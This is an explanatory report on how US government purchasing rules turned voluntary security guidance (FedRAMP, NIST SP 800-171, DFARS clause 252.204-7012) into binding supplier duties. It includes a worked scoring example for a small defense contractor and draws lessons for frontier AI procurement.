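# How voluntary security frameworks became binding through US government purchasing rules, and what that predicts for frontier AI

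## How can a purchase contract make voluntary guidance binding?

US government agencies buy goods and services from private suppliers through federal procurement. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) puts the total at more than $760 billion a year. Every purchase requires a contract, and an agency can decline to sign unless the seller accepts its terms. Since the early 2010s, agencies have used these terms to require suppliers to follow technical security guidance that private firms had been free to ignore.

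Three programs dominate that history. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists security requirements for contractors whose own computers hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Defense Department's program for checking that contractors meet the security terms they have signed. In July 2026, the department suspended the move to CMMC's third-party assessment stage.

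This history matters for AI because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now also sell to the federal government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST, tests their models under voluntary agreements. Schoemaker proposed that agencies enforce AI risk standards through contracts, as they had done with security standards. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) argued in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that a new White House framework for testing frontier models, though voluntary on its face, could without any new statute become compulsory for anyone selling to the government.

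### Who writes the terms and who signs them

Congress occasionally writes a purchasing rule into statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. More often, Congress sets a general duty and leaves the detail to the executive branch. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turns statutes and presidential orders into instructions for agencies, usually as memoranda. These memoranda govern agencies, so a private company that disregards one breaks no law. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards but does not enforce them.

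The Federal Acquisition Regulation (2025), or FAR, governs most federal buying. The government began rewriting its text that year. Four officials issue it jointly as the FAR Council: the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy (who works within OMB), the Secretary of Defense, and the heads of the General Services Administration and NASA. The FAR contains standard contract terms, called clauses, and rules for which contracts must include them. An agency may add its own regulations if they do not conflict with the FAR. The Defense Department's supplement is the DFARS.

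Agencies can also depart from the FAR through "deviations", which may drop, reword or tighten a clause. A class deviation does this for many contracts at once without changing the published regulation. An agency usually needs the FAR Council's approval, but it may go ahead if the Council doesn't answer within five business days. According to the law firm Wiley's September 2026 alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, virtually all agencies were already buying under the rewritten FAR text through deviations, while the Council had opened only eight of the 12 formal rulemakings that would make it permanent.

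Under the rewrite, FAR sections that no statute requires also expire unless the Council renews them every four years. OMB (2026) describes a comprehensive review with public input at least that often. The expiry rule covers the FAR but does not mention agency supplements such as the DFARS.

All of this reaches a supplier through the contracting officer, the only official who may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Authority* (2026), contracting officers can bind the government only within their delegated authority, and before signing they must confirm that the contract meets every requirement of law, executive order and regulation. A government engineer has no power to alter the terms, so a supplier must still meet a security requirement even if an engineer says to ignore it.

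### The 2002 security act and the gap it left

The modern security rules start with the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA). The act required each agency head to protect the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach could do, including on systems that contractors ran for the agency (U.S. Code, 2008). OMB had to review each agency's security program at least once a year and approve or disapprove it, and inspectors general or outside auditors did a separate evaluation every year. Congress replaced the act in 2014, but the current text, the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, keeps the agencies' duties, including those for contractor-run systems.

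NIST's job was to write the standards. Agencies use its FIPS 199 to sort their systems into low, moderate and high impact, FIPS 200 for minimum requirements in 17 areas, and SP 800-53 as a catalog of controls, the specific safeguards that meet those requirements. A FIPS is a Federal Information Processing Standard. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards* requires the Secretary of Commerce to make minimum security standards "compulsory and binding". The President may disapprove or modify them, but NIST notes that agency heads may not waive a mandatory one. An SP is a Special Publication, which is guidance, but agencies must still follow the security guidance because, as NIST explained in 2008, OMB policy requires it.

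So even guidance was compulsory inside the government quite early, but the requirement did not extend to a company's own network. FISMA covers systems that a firm operates on behalf of an agency, such as a payroll system that a contractor runs for a federal department. A shipbuilder that stores Navy drawings on its ordinary office servers runs those servers for itself, so FISMA does not cover them, even though the drawings are just as useful to a foreign intelligence service there. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Viscuso and colleagues, 2016), the first revision of SP 800-171, addresses this case.

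### From a NIST publication to a supplier's duty

SP 800-171 does not by itself require companies to do anything. Ross and colleagues called its contents recommended requirements and stated that nongovernmental organizations could use it "on a voluntary basis". They also stated that agencies were meant to put the requirements into contracts. NIST repeated that intention for Revision 2, which has 110 requirements.

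Next, a contract clause cites the publication. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor's own systems that handle covered information to follow the version of SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued" (a solicitation is the document that invites bids). The clause makes a long technical document binding without reproducing it, and a revision by NIST can change what new contracts require unless the department fixes the version. Other clauses state their requirements in their own text. The FAR's basic safeguarding clause lists 15. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* reports that the government left these requirements unchanged when it renumbered the clause in the FAR rewrite.

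Then a contracting officer puts the clause into a solicitation and contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Clauses Incorporated by Reference* (1998), a clause that appears only as a number and title has the same force as its full text, so a single line can bind a supplier to all 110 requirements. Since the 1963 decision *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, courts have also read some omitted clauses into contracts where regulation made the clause mandatory and it expressed an important procurement policy.

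Once the supplier signs, the government can enforce the duty like any other contract term. It can withhold payment, terminate the contract or record a poor performance rating that hurts the firm's later bids. But a new FAR clause applies to solicitations issued after it takes effect, and an officer can add it to an existing contract only by giving the supplier something in return, called appropriate consideration. A company in the middle of a long contract may therefore go years without being bound by a clause that its competitors have already signed.

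A main contractor often sends government information to subcontractors, with whom the government has no contract. The clause therefore requires the main contractor to put the same term in its subcontracts, which is called flow-down. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a notice from a defense-industry information-sharing group, the clause goes into all Defense Department contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf commercial items, and into subcontracts whose work involves covered defense information or operationally critical support. Tillipman points out that main contractors have reason to pass terms down even where no clause requires it, since they answer to the government for failures in their supply chains. An AI company whose model is part of another firm's product could become bound by federal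 terms this way without signing a federal contract.

### Three things "binding" can mean

People describe all of these rules as "mandatory", which hides a difference in who has to do what.

| Sense of "binding" | Who owes the duty | Where it comes from | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on agencies | Government officials | A statute, a mandatory federal standard or an OMB memorandum | Bad audit findings, pressure from OMB and Congress |
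| Binding on suppliers | The company that signed | A clause in a contract or subcontract | Loss of payment or of the contract, and possible lawsuits |
| Required in practice | Nobody | The preferences of buyers | Lost sales |

FedRAMP shows how a duty on agencies can become a practical requirement for sellers. *Authority & Responsibility*, published by FedRAMP, states that law and OMB policy require agencies to use FedRAMP's processes. A cloud company breaks no rule if it never seeks a FedRAMP assessment, but agencies will find it hard to buy from.

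A duty can also bind suppliers even if nobody outside the company checks that they comply. A deviation memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, cites the order that suspended the next phase of CMMC. That order still requires contractors to comply with Revision 2 of SP 800-171 under clause 252.204-7012.

Practical requirements can spread well beyond government. Tillipman gives the example of section 508, under which vendors had to document that their products were accessible. Other large buyers began asking for the same documents, and many vendors found one accessible product cheaper than two product lines. Schoemaker makes a similar claim for NIST's cybersecurity framework, which he calls a de facto standard worldwide. To show that purchasing rules helped bring this about, he relies on the views of members of Congress and industry leaders, which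 are weaker evidence than data on who adopted the framework and why.

### Conditions of award and scoring advantages

An agency can ask bidders for a security credential in two ways. It can make the credential a condition of award and reject any bid without it, however good or cheap. Or it can treat the credential as a scoring advantage that improves the bidder's technical rating or lowers the risk evaluators see in the bid, but a firm without it can still win on other grounds. Tillipman calls these the floor and the discriminator, and she thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at first because it changes behavior before anyone has announced a mandate.

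A scoring advantage for firms that hold a credential can turn into a requirement to hold it. If only three firms have the credential, an agency that requires it excludes most potential bidders, and an excluded firm can file a protest arguing that the requirement exceeds what the agency needs. A scoring advantage carries less of that risk and gives firms a reason to obtain the credential. Once most serious bidders have it, the agency can make it pass/fail and exclude few of them. Few buying teams can judge a complicated technology themselves, so they also have a standing reason to prefer a credential issued by someone else.

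Tillipman cites FedRAMP and CMMC as assurance frameworks that became requirements over time. Both did, though CMMC had the retreat already mentioned. They are less useful as evidence of a general tendency, because she chose them from frameworks that became binding, which excludes any that remained preferences.

### The False Claims Act

Ordinary contract remedies depend on the agency noticing a breach and caring about it. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to fight fraud by Civil War suppliers, gives other people a reason to notice. This civil law lets the government recover money it paid on false claims, including false invoices.

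The government has to prove that the claim was false. An invoice for goods that never arrived is clearly false. An accurate invoice can also count as false if the supplier lied about its compliance to win the contract, or if the invoice makes specific statements about the goods or services that are misleading because the supplier did not disclose that it broke an important requirement. The Supreme Court accepted this last theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* in 2016.

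The supplier must also have acted knowingly, which means with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. A company that makes an honest mistake, such as misreading a technical requirement in good faith, has a defense, but one that signs a statement of compliance without checking that it is true may not.

Most of the argument in security cases is likely to be about materiality, meaning whether the falsehood could have influenced the decision to pay. Labeling a requirement "material" in the contract helps the government but does not prove materiality. In *Escobar*, the Court treated it as strong evidence against materiality if the government regularly pays in full while knowing of the violation. Agencies therefore weaken their own cases when they tolerate shortfalls. Some agencies now call requirements material in their rules in advance. Tillipman reports that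 the Department of Energy treats compliance with certain AI principles as "material" to eligibility for award and payment.

A supplier who loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person with inside knowledge, typically an employee, can sue in the government's name and keep a share of the recovery. That share is generally 15 to 25 percent if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The act also applies to a subcontractor who causes someone else to submit a false claim.

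### A machine shop signs

Suppose a machine shop with 30 employees wins a $400,000 Navy order for valve parts. The contract lists clause 252.204-7012 by number. The Navy sends drawings marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the shop saves them on the same server as its accounts. Under the clause, that server now has to meet SP 800-171, and the shop has to report any break-in within 72 hours of discovering it. If the shop emails a drawing to a plating firm it has hired, its subcontract with that firm has to contain the clause too.

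The parts arrive on time and fit. But before the award, the owner had posted a perfect score of 110 in the Supplier Performance Risk System, the database where the department keeps contractors' self-assessments. His IT manager had told him in writing that the server lacked multifactor authentication, one of the 110 requirements.

The IT manager sues. The score was false and her email is strong evidence of knowledge, so the main disputes are over materiality and money. If she and the government can show that the Navy would never have awarded the contract to a company with that gap, they can argue that the loss is the full $400,000, which trebles to $1.2 million before penalties on eight invoices. With the government running the case, her share would be $180,000 to $300,000. The owner's lawyer will answer that the Navy has working valves and lost, at most, the value of the missing safeguard.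 If a court values that at $40,000, the trebled damages are $120,000, and penalties may add about the same amount.

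## How did FedRAMP become a requirement for selling cloud services to the government?

A cloud provider serves many customers from its own computers, so one thorough security review could in principle serve every buyer. In 2011, however, McClure (2011), in *Cloud Computing*, told a House subcommittee that each federal agency typically ran its own security review of every IT system it acquired. McClure was an official of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies and would soon run FedRAMP. He said the reviews varied in quality, so agencies put little trust in one another's work and repeated it. Agencies had reported spending $300 million a year on security reviews of all their IT systems, but nobody had worked out how much of that went to repeat reviews of the same cloud service.

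The White House wanted agencies to move to the cloud under its Cloud First policy and saw the repeated reviews as an obstacle. OMB created FedRAMP to remove that obstacle. FedScoop reported at the launch that the federal chief information officer, Steven VanRoekel, predicted savings of 30 to 40 percent on cloud computing costs.

### The 2011 memo

*Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011), a memo to the chief information officers of federal agencies, set out the program on December 8, 2011. An agency had to use FedRAMP whenever it authorized a cloud service, and its contracts had to require the provider to meet FedRAMP's security requirements. Every April 30, the agency had to submit a list of the cloud services that could not meet those requirements, with reasons and a proposed fix. Services that agencies were already using or buying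 had two years to comply after FedRAMP opened in June 2012. The memo exempted private clouds that an agency kept inside a federal facility for its own use.

A provider took on a duty only when an agency wrote FedRAMP into its contract. FedRAMP is an imperfect example of voluntary guidance becoming binding, because its controls came from NIST SP 800-53, which agencies already had to follow, and FISMA already covered systems that contractors ran for agencies. In 2010, a company hosting federal data faced separate security demands from each agency it served. From 2012, agencies were supposed to make the same demands and share the evidence that a provider had met them. The change was greater for a company that had sold only to private customers. It had been free to ignore SP 800-53, but now it needed to meet several hundred of the catalog's controls before an agency was supposed to use its product.

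### From application to authorization

Until the recent redesign, a provider began by sorting its service into an impact level, based on how much harm would follow if someone stole, altered or cut off the information. Limited harm made the service low impact, serious harm made it moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm made it high, a level that law enforcement and health systems often need. The level determined how many controls applied. When the program opened, a low-impact service had to meet 116 controls and a moderate one 297, according to a 2012 presentation on NIST's website. FedRAMP had added 46 of those for the particular risks of shared systems, and the rest came from NIST's baselines.

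The provider then wrote a system security plan that described how it met each control. It hired a third-party assessor, which tested the controls and wrote a report. The provider chooses and pays this firm, which is a conflict of interest. For every weakness in the report, the provider listed a fix and a due date in a remediation plan. These documents formed the authorization package.

A senior agency official, called the authorizing official, read the package and decided whether the agency could accept the remaining risk. The official could authorize a service with unresolved weaknesses if the plan for fixing them was good enough. After authorization, FedRAMP's office reviewed the package and listed the service in a public catalog, the FedRAMP Marketplace.

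A second agency could then rely on the same package and issue its own letter without paying for a new assessment. It still had to handle the controls that fall to the customer, such as deciding which of its employees get accounts. The provider had to keep reporting on its security and have an assessor retest a core set of controls at least once a year, a process FedRAMP calls continuous monitoring.

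A provider could get the first signature in two ways. One was to apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. The board picked services that many agencies were likely to want and reviewed them in depth. Its approval was provisional because it could not accept risk on behalf of another agency, so each agency that used the service still had to sign for itself.

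Every other provider needed a sponsor, meaning an agency willing to review the package first. Sponsors were hard to find because the first agency pays for the review and later ones get most of the benefit at little cost, so each agency does better by waiting. Four providers told congressional auditors that agencies wanted their services but did not want to sponsor them. A trade group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. A company could thus meet every control and still be unable to sell to the government because no agency would sponsor it.

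### How well agencies obeyed the memo

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the program twice. Its *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) surveyed 24 major agencies, all of which replied, and 83 providers, of which 47 replied. It also reviewed the authorization documents for ten systems at four agencies. GAO warns that the results cannot be generalized to all agencies or providers.

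Fifteen of the 24 agencies admitted to using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized. One agency used 90 of them, and the other 14 used 157 between them. Seven agencies said they used only authorized services, and two did not answer. In the same survey, 23 agencies reported 590 authorizations through FedRAMP, so the 247 unauthorized services were a large minority of the total. Thirty-one of the 47 providers said that agencies had used their unauthorized services in fiscal year 2017, when the rule had applied in full for about three years.

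Some agencies said they used cloud services without FedRAMP authorization because no authorized provider met their needs. One official said providers would not pay for the process without enough federal customers to justify the cost. Another agency had authorized a service itself because the provider was still going through the FedRAMP process. No agency faced consequences for ignoring the rule, and GAO said OMB's failure to check compliance was another reason agencies used unauthorized services. OMB reviewed data on authorized services but collected none on the others, although the 2011 memo had told agencies to report every year on services that did not meet the requirements.

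Agencies that did use FedRAMP also completed its paperwork unevenly. At the four agencies, the security reports fully summarized the tests of the agency's own controls for only three of the ten systems. Almost half of the 24 agencies still told GAO that the program had made their data more secure, but this was the opinion of the officials who ran the program at those agencies, and GAO did not test it against breaches or other outcomes.

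Use of the program was still growing quickly. The 24 agencies had 390 FedRAMP authorizations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019. These figures count letters that agencies chose to send to FedRAMP, so better reporting may explain part of the rise. A service with ten agency customers also counts ten times. By April 2023 the number was 1,478, covering about 300 services, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). That is close to five agencies per service, which suggests that reuse, the program's main purpose, was happening.

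Noncompliance had declined but not disappeared. Nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told OMB that they were using unauthorized services in the last quarter of 2022. Fourteen reported using only authorized ones. The Defense Department reported separately, and its data are classified. OMB and GSA wrote a procedure for monitoring compliance in September 2023, almost four years after GAO asked for one, and had not fully implemented it when the second audit came out.

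### What an authorization cost

For the 2024 report, GAO also asked six agencies and 13 providers about their costs. Their answers are estimates because hardly any of them had tracked actual spending.

| Who paid | Estimated cost of one authorization | Who gave figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring agency | Mostly $69,000 to $400,000; lowest $12,000, highest $706,000 | 5 of 6 agencies |
| Provider | $300,000 to $3.7 million | 8 of 13 providers |

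The ranges are wide partly because respondents counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only the outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which included its staff, its contractors and the cost of rebuilding its infrastructure to meet federal requirements. Even $367,000 is a serious expense for a young company with one interested agency, and the company has to spend it before knowing how many other agencies will buy. GAO concluded that OMB could not tell whether FedRAMP was reducing costs, so nobody can check VanRoekel's forecast.

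### Congress writes it into law

The FedRAMP Authorization Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It made FedRAMP a statutory program within GSA and provided for a new FedRAMP Board to replace the joint board. The act's most important provision for sellers is the presumption of adequacy. If a service has a FedRAMP authorization at moderate impact, an agency that wants it for moderate or low-impact work must presume that the existing security assessment is adequate.

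An agency can overcome the presumption by showing a "demonstrable need" for stricter security or by finding the existing package "wholly or substantially deficient" for its decision. If it then does more work and issues a new authorization, it has to record why the old package fell short. Before the act, an agency had to satisfy itself that another agency's review was sound before reusing it, but now it has to give reasons for rejecting one. The head of each agency remains responsible for its security under FISMA, and the presumption doesn't oblige an agency to buy.

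An expiry clause in the act removes its sections from the U.S. Code in December 2027, five years after enactment (FedRAMP, 2022), although FedRAMP's *Our Origin Story* says the act made the program "a permanent fixture" of federal cybersecurity. The program could probably survive the expiry, since it ran for 11 years on an OMB memo alone, but the law would no longer instruct agencies to accept one another's assessments.

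On July 25, 2024, OMB issued the guidance that the act required, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). The memo, known as M-24-15, canceled the 2011 memo and restated each party's responsibilities. Agencies must obtain and maintain a FedRAMP authorization for cloud services that handle federal information on their behalf. The memo exempts search engines, social media and services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk, among others. It also lets agencies try an unauthorized service for up to 12 months under a temporary authorization.

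Young also let agencies make an authorization a condition of award only if enough vendors hold one for effective competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. When too few vendors hold one, a company without an authorization may still win the contract, but it must get one before the agency can use the service beyond a trial. Agencies must also write FedRAMP's requirements into the relevant contracts, as they had to under VanRoekel's memo.

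The memo addressed the sponsor problem by letting FedRAMP's director sign a "program authorization" for a service that had no sponsor but that several agencies could be expected to use.

### Crisis and redesign

The old process broke down before the new one existed. FedRAMP (2025) describes a program "operating in crisis" in late 2024. The joint board had stopped work for nearly a year, close to 90 services were waiting for a final decision, and the program planned to finish 50 in the coming year. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The program's new leaders wrote this account and had a motive to make what they inherited look bad, but members of Congress and industry groups had made similar complaints at the time. Representative Nancy Mace objected in September 2024 that the government had closed one route to authorization before opening another.

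FedRAMP put nearly all its staff on the backlog, and the board changed the purpose of the final review from eliminating all risk to making sure that agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves. Final review times fell below 30 days, and the program completed 144 authorizations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, more than five times its earlier yearly average. Many of those authorizations came from the backlog, where applicants had already done most of the work.

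In March 2025 GSA announced a replacement process called FedRAMP 20x. The older process is now known as Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. Under Rev5 a provider mostly files written descriptions of its controls, and an assessor checks them at one point in time. Under 20x the provider has to show that it meets a set of "key security indicators", largely with automated evidence that it keeps up to date. According to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, the first pilot produced an initial 12 low-impact authorizations from 26 submissions, and the second, which ended in March 2026, produced eight moderate-impact authorizations from 14 submissions.

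The program then put its requirements into a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which opened 20x to all providers. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the rulebook on June 25, and it took effect on July 4. By then, FedRAMP had renamed its own approval a "certification" and replaced the impact levels with four classes. Class A is a new entry tier, and classes B, C and D correspond roughly to low, moderate and high. According to the hosting company GovDataHosting, FedRAMP changed the word because it certifies that a service completed its assessment, but only an agency can authorize the service's use.

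### What a vendor must do at the end of 2026

A company that wants to sell a cloud service to an agency first has to check whether the service will handle federal information. If it will, the company can apply under 20x for class A, B or C. Class A is the cheapest. *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process* (Maynard, 2026) describes the January proposal, which would let a service reach the lowest level with an outside audit it already had, such as SOC 2 Type II, a common commercial audit of security practices. The company would also have to match the audit's findings to some of FedRAMP's indicators.

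Class D, the highest class, is still in development under 20x, so providers that need it must use Rev5, usually with an agency sponsor. FedRAMP published draft requirements for a Class D pilot in October. In August, it also opened a temporary Rev5 route for certain Class B and C providers, including some whose sponsors had dropped out. After certification, each agency customer must still issue its own authorization.

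Companies that are already certified have separate deadlines. Some come from FedRAMP's announcement, and the December and February dates come from *Time for a Change*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | Providers must have adopted the new rules on finding, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities |
| January 1, 2027 | The 2026 rules become mandatory for everyone, with grace periods for some parts |
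| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| February 1, 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that do not comply lose certification |
| December 31, 2028 | The 2026 rules expire, and a new set replaces them |

Since January 2026, certified providers have had to respond to security messages from FedRAMP, which sends test messages every quarter to see who answers. Some security incidents now require notice within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

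In the second half of 2026, FedRAMP counted more than 530 certified services and more than 275 federal agencies with access to them. Nearly all the services earned certification under Rev5. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full class C certification under 20x on November 2.

### Does the redesign check more or less?

The argument for 20x is that a yearly assessment misses problems that arise after it. An assessor who tests a control in March can't detect a server that someone misconfigures in May. Continuous automated checks can, and agencies can see the results without waiting for a report. The new vulnerability rules also require providers to look for weaknesses far more often. The public catalog now shows when a certified service is under a corrective action plan.

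Automation works best on facts that software can read, such as whether a database is encrypted. It is harder to automate a check on whether staff would follow the incident plan. Under the old process, providers at least had to write that plan down, and an assessor could question it. Crowell & Moring report that the 2026 rules retire both the system security plan and the remediation plan. Under the new approach, providers also notify agencies of significant changes to a service instead of waiting for approval.

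The larger loss may be the scrutiny that sponsors and the joint board provided. A sponsor examined a package because it was about to trust the service with its own data, and the joint board added a second, skeptical review for the most widely used services. The program route has no sponsor, and the joint board no longer exists. FedRAMP's reviewers now aim to inform agencies and leave the judgment of risk to them, but under the 2022 act agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate. An agency with a strong security team can still read the evidence and object. However, GAO found in 2024 that five of the six agencies it questioned lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor authorizations, and such agencies have little reason to look closely at a service that already has a presumption in its favor.

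## How did NIST SP 800-171 become a term of defense contracts?

FedRAMP covers cloud services that agencies use. The Defense Department was also concerned about its suppliers' own office networks, which the 2002 security act did not cover. Between 2010 and 2017, the government named the information it wanted to protect, wrote a standard for protecting it and put that standard into defense contracts. For several years afterward, the department had little idea how many suppliers met the standard.

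### One name for sensitive information

Before 2010, federal agencies had invented more than 100 labels for documents that were sensitive but not classified, such as "For Official Use Only". A company working for several agencies could not tell from a label how it was supposed to handle a document. On November 4, 2010, President Obama's Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (Federal Register, 2010), replaced the labels with a single category, CUI, and put the National Archives in charge.

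The Archives took almost six years to write the detailed rules, which it published on September 14, 2016, according to the Federal Register (2025). Under those rules, agencies had to use SP 800-171 when they set security requirements for CUI on contractors' systems.

### From the 2013 clause to the 2017 deadline

In November 2013, without waiting for the Archives, the Defense Department issued the first version of DFARS clause 252.204-7012. It covered only technical information with a military or space use. The clause listed about 50 controls from SP 800-53, and a contractor could skip one if it explained in writing why the control did not apply or what it did instead. Contractors also had 72 hours to report a break-in.

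In June 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, which it had cut down from the federal catalog for use by private organizations. The department adopted it within about ten weeks. An interim rule of August 26, 2015 removed the list of controls from the clause, put SP 800-171 in its place and widened the clause to cover other kinds of sensitive defense information. An interim rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. Companies bidding that autumn therefore had to meet a new standard of 109 requirements when they won the contract, or persuade the department's chief information officer beforehand that an alternative was equally good. (NIST added the 110th requirement, a written security plan, in December 2016.)

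Industry groups objected that few companies could comply so fast. Many had trouble with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In October 2015, the department gave contractors up to nine months to install it. On December 30, after a public meeting with industry, the department issued a second interim rule that gave them until December 31, 2017 to meet the whole standard. In exchange, a company had to tell the department's chief information officer, within 30 days of winning a contract, which requirements it did not yet meet. The second rule also required contractors to pass the requirements on only to subcontractors whose work involved the protected information or critical support to military operations. The department made the rule final in October 2016.

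The objections postponed the duty by more than two years and narrowed it, but the standard itself survived intact.

### What the clause demands

The clause has changed little since then. The May 2024 version, DFARS's *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires "adequate security" on every contractor system that holds covered defense information, with SP 800-171 as the minimum. A contractor that cannot use a particular safeguard may ask the chief information officer to accept a substitute or rule that the requirement does not apply. Any cloud provider that stores the information for a contractor must meet security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline, so a firm with no direct dealings with FedRAMP may still have to choose its email service by FedRAMP's standards.

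After discovering an incident, the contractor must work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder may have reached, and report to the department within 72 hours. Filing the report requires a digital certificate, so a company that doesn't already have one must spend part of the 72 hours getting it. The contractor must also send in any malicious software it isolates, keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access if they ask.

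Companies might hide break-ins if reporting one counted as admitting a breach of contract. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) keeps a rule meant to prevent this. Contracting officers may not treat a report, by itself, as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate, but they may still consider the incident in an overall review of compliance.

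Subcontractors owe the same duties and report incidents directly to the department. They give the main contractor only the report's tracking number, so that contractor learns of the incident without seeing a competitor's or partner's confidential details.

### How a plan came to count as implementation

As the 2017 deadline approached, many companies were still far from meeting all 110 requirements. The clause said they "shall implement" SP 800-171 by December 31, and the department had to decide what that meant for companies that had not met them all.

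In September 2017, the Defense Department's procurement policy office advised that a company could document implementation with a system security plan and a plan for meeting any remaining requirements. In December, Ellen Lord, the department's top acquisition official, told a Senate committee that the only requirement for that year was to lay out a plan.

This reading had some basis in the standard. One of the 110 requirements is to have plans for correcting deficiencies, so NIST plainly expected some. The reading also let small manufacturers keep doing business with the department. But the clause set no deadline for finishing a remediation plan, and companies generally did not have to submit their plans unless the government asked. A contractor that met 105 requirements and one that met 30 could both say they had implemented SP 800-171, and a contracting officer comparing their bids would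 see no difference.

### The 2020 rule: posting a score

In February 2019, the department told its contract management agency to develop a standard way of measuring compliance across a whole company, instead of contract by contract. The agency tested the method that year. An interim rule, the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), then added the method to contracts. The rule was published on September 29, 2020, and took effect two months later. It also introduced third-party certification, which had a separate and more troubled history.

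The rule set up three levels of assessment. In a basic assessment, the contractor scores itself, so the department officially rates its confidence in the score as "Low". In a medium assessment, government staff read the contractor's security plan and look for descriptions that do not satisfy the requirements. A high assessment adds evidence and demonstrations, such as recent scan results or a working login with multifactor authentication.

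Under DFARS's *252.204-7019 Notice of NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), a bidder that had to implement SP 800-171 needed an assessment no more than three years old to be considered for award. The contracting officer checked that a score was in the Supplier Performance Risk System. Main contractors could not give covered work to a subcontractor that had no assessment.

The rule set no minimum score. A company with a negative score could still win a contract if it had posted the score and the date it expected to reach 110. But the company now had to make a specific claim to the government, which could later turn out to be false.

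### How the score works

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* gives the full scoring method. A company starts with 110 points and loses a fixed number for each requirement it does not meet. It loses 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, 3 if the damage would be specific and confined, and 1 if the effect would be limited or indirect.

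| Points lost if unmet | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Limiting access to authorized users |
| 3 or 5, depending on how much is in place | 2 | Multifactor authentication; validated encryption |
| 3 | 14 | Encrypting CUI on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Limiting failed login attempts |
| No score possible | 1 | Having a system security plan |

A company that had a security plan but met none of the other requirements would lose 313 points and score -203. If a company has no plan, the assessor cannot give a score and records that the company does not comply with the clause.

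Take the machine shop that posted a false 110. Suppose that its IT manager had checked the server against all 110 requirements before the owner posted anything, and found these gaps:

| Gap | Requirements unmet | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The server keeps no activity logs | 8 | 18 |
| No user has multifactor authentication | 1 | 5 |
| An outside technician connects remotely with only a password | 1 | 5 |
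| Nobody scans for vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| The shop encrypts drawings with software that lacks federal validation | 1 | 3 |
| Nobody has tested the plan for responding to a break-in | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 37 |

The score is 110 minus 37, or 73. The shop loses the most points on logging because one missing tool makes it fail eight requirements: creating the logs (5 points), tracing actions to individual users (3), correlating records to investigate suspicious activity (5) and five lesser duties worth 1 each. The score is much lower than the number of requirements the shop meets, which is 97 of 110.

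Some shortcomings do not lower the shop's score. It bans wireless connections, so it loses no points on the two wireless requirements as long as it has a policy to enforce the ban. The controller on one old lathe cannot run antivirus software. If the security plan describes the lathe and how the shop limits the risk, the method treats the lathe as an isolated exception and counts the requirement as met.

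The IT manager also needs a remediation plan for the 13 unmet requirements. Writing one earns no points back, but omitting it lowers the score by 3 more points, to 70. The scoring method is much stricter than the 2017 advice. Contractors can still document implementation with the security plan and the remediation plan, but an unfinished requirement counts as not implemented, even if the work is 75 percent complete. The main exception is a temporary problem with a safeguard that was already working, such as a software patch that invalidates the encryption's certification.

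If the shop buys a logging service that meets all eight requirements, its score rises to 91. If it then turns on multifactor authentication for administrators and remote users, it regains 5 points for the technician and 2 of the 5 it lost for its own staff, raising its score to 98. The weights give a company a reason to make the most valuable fixes first.

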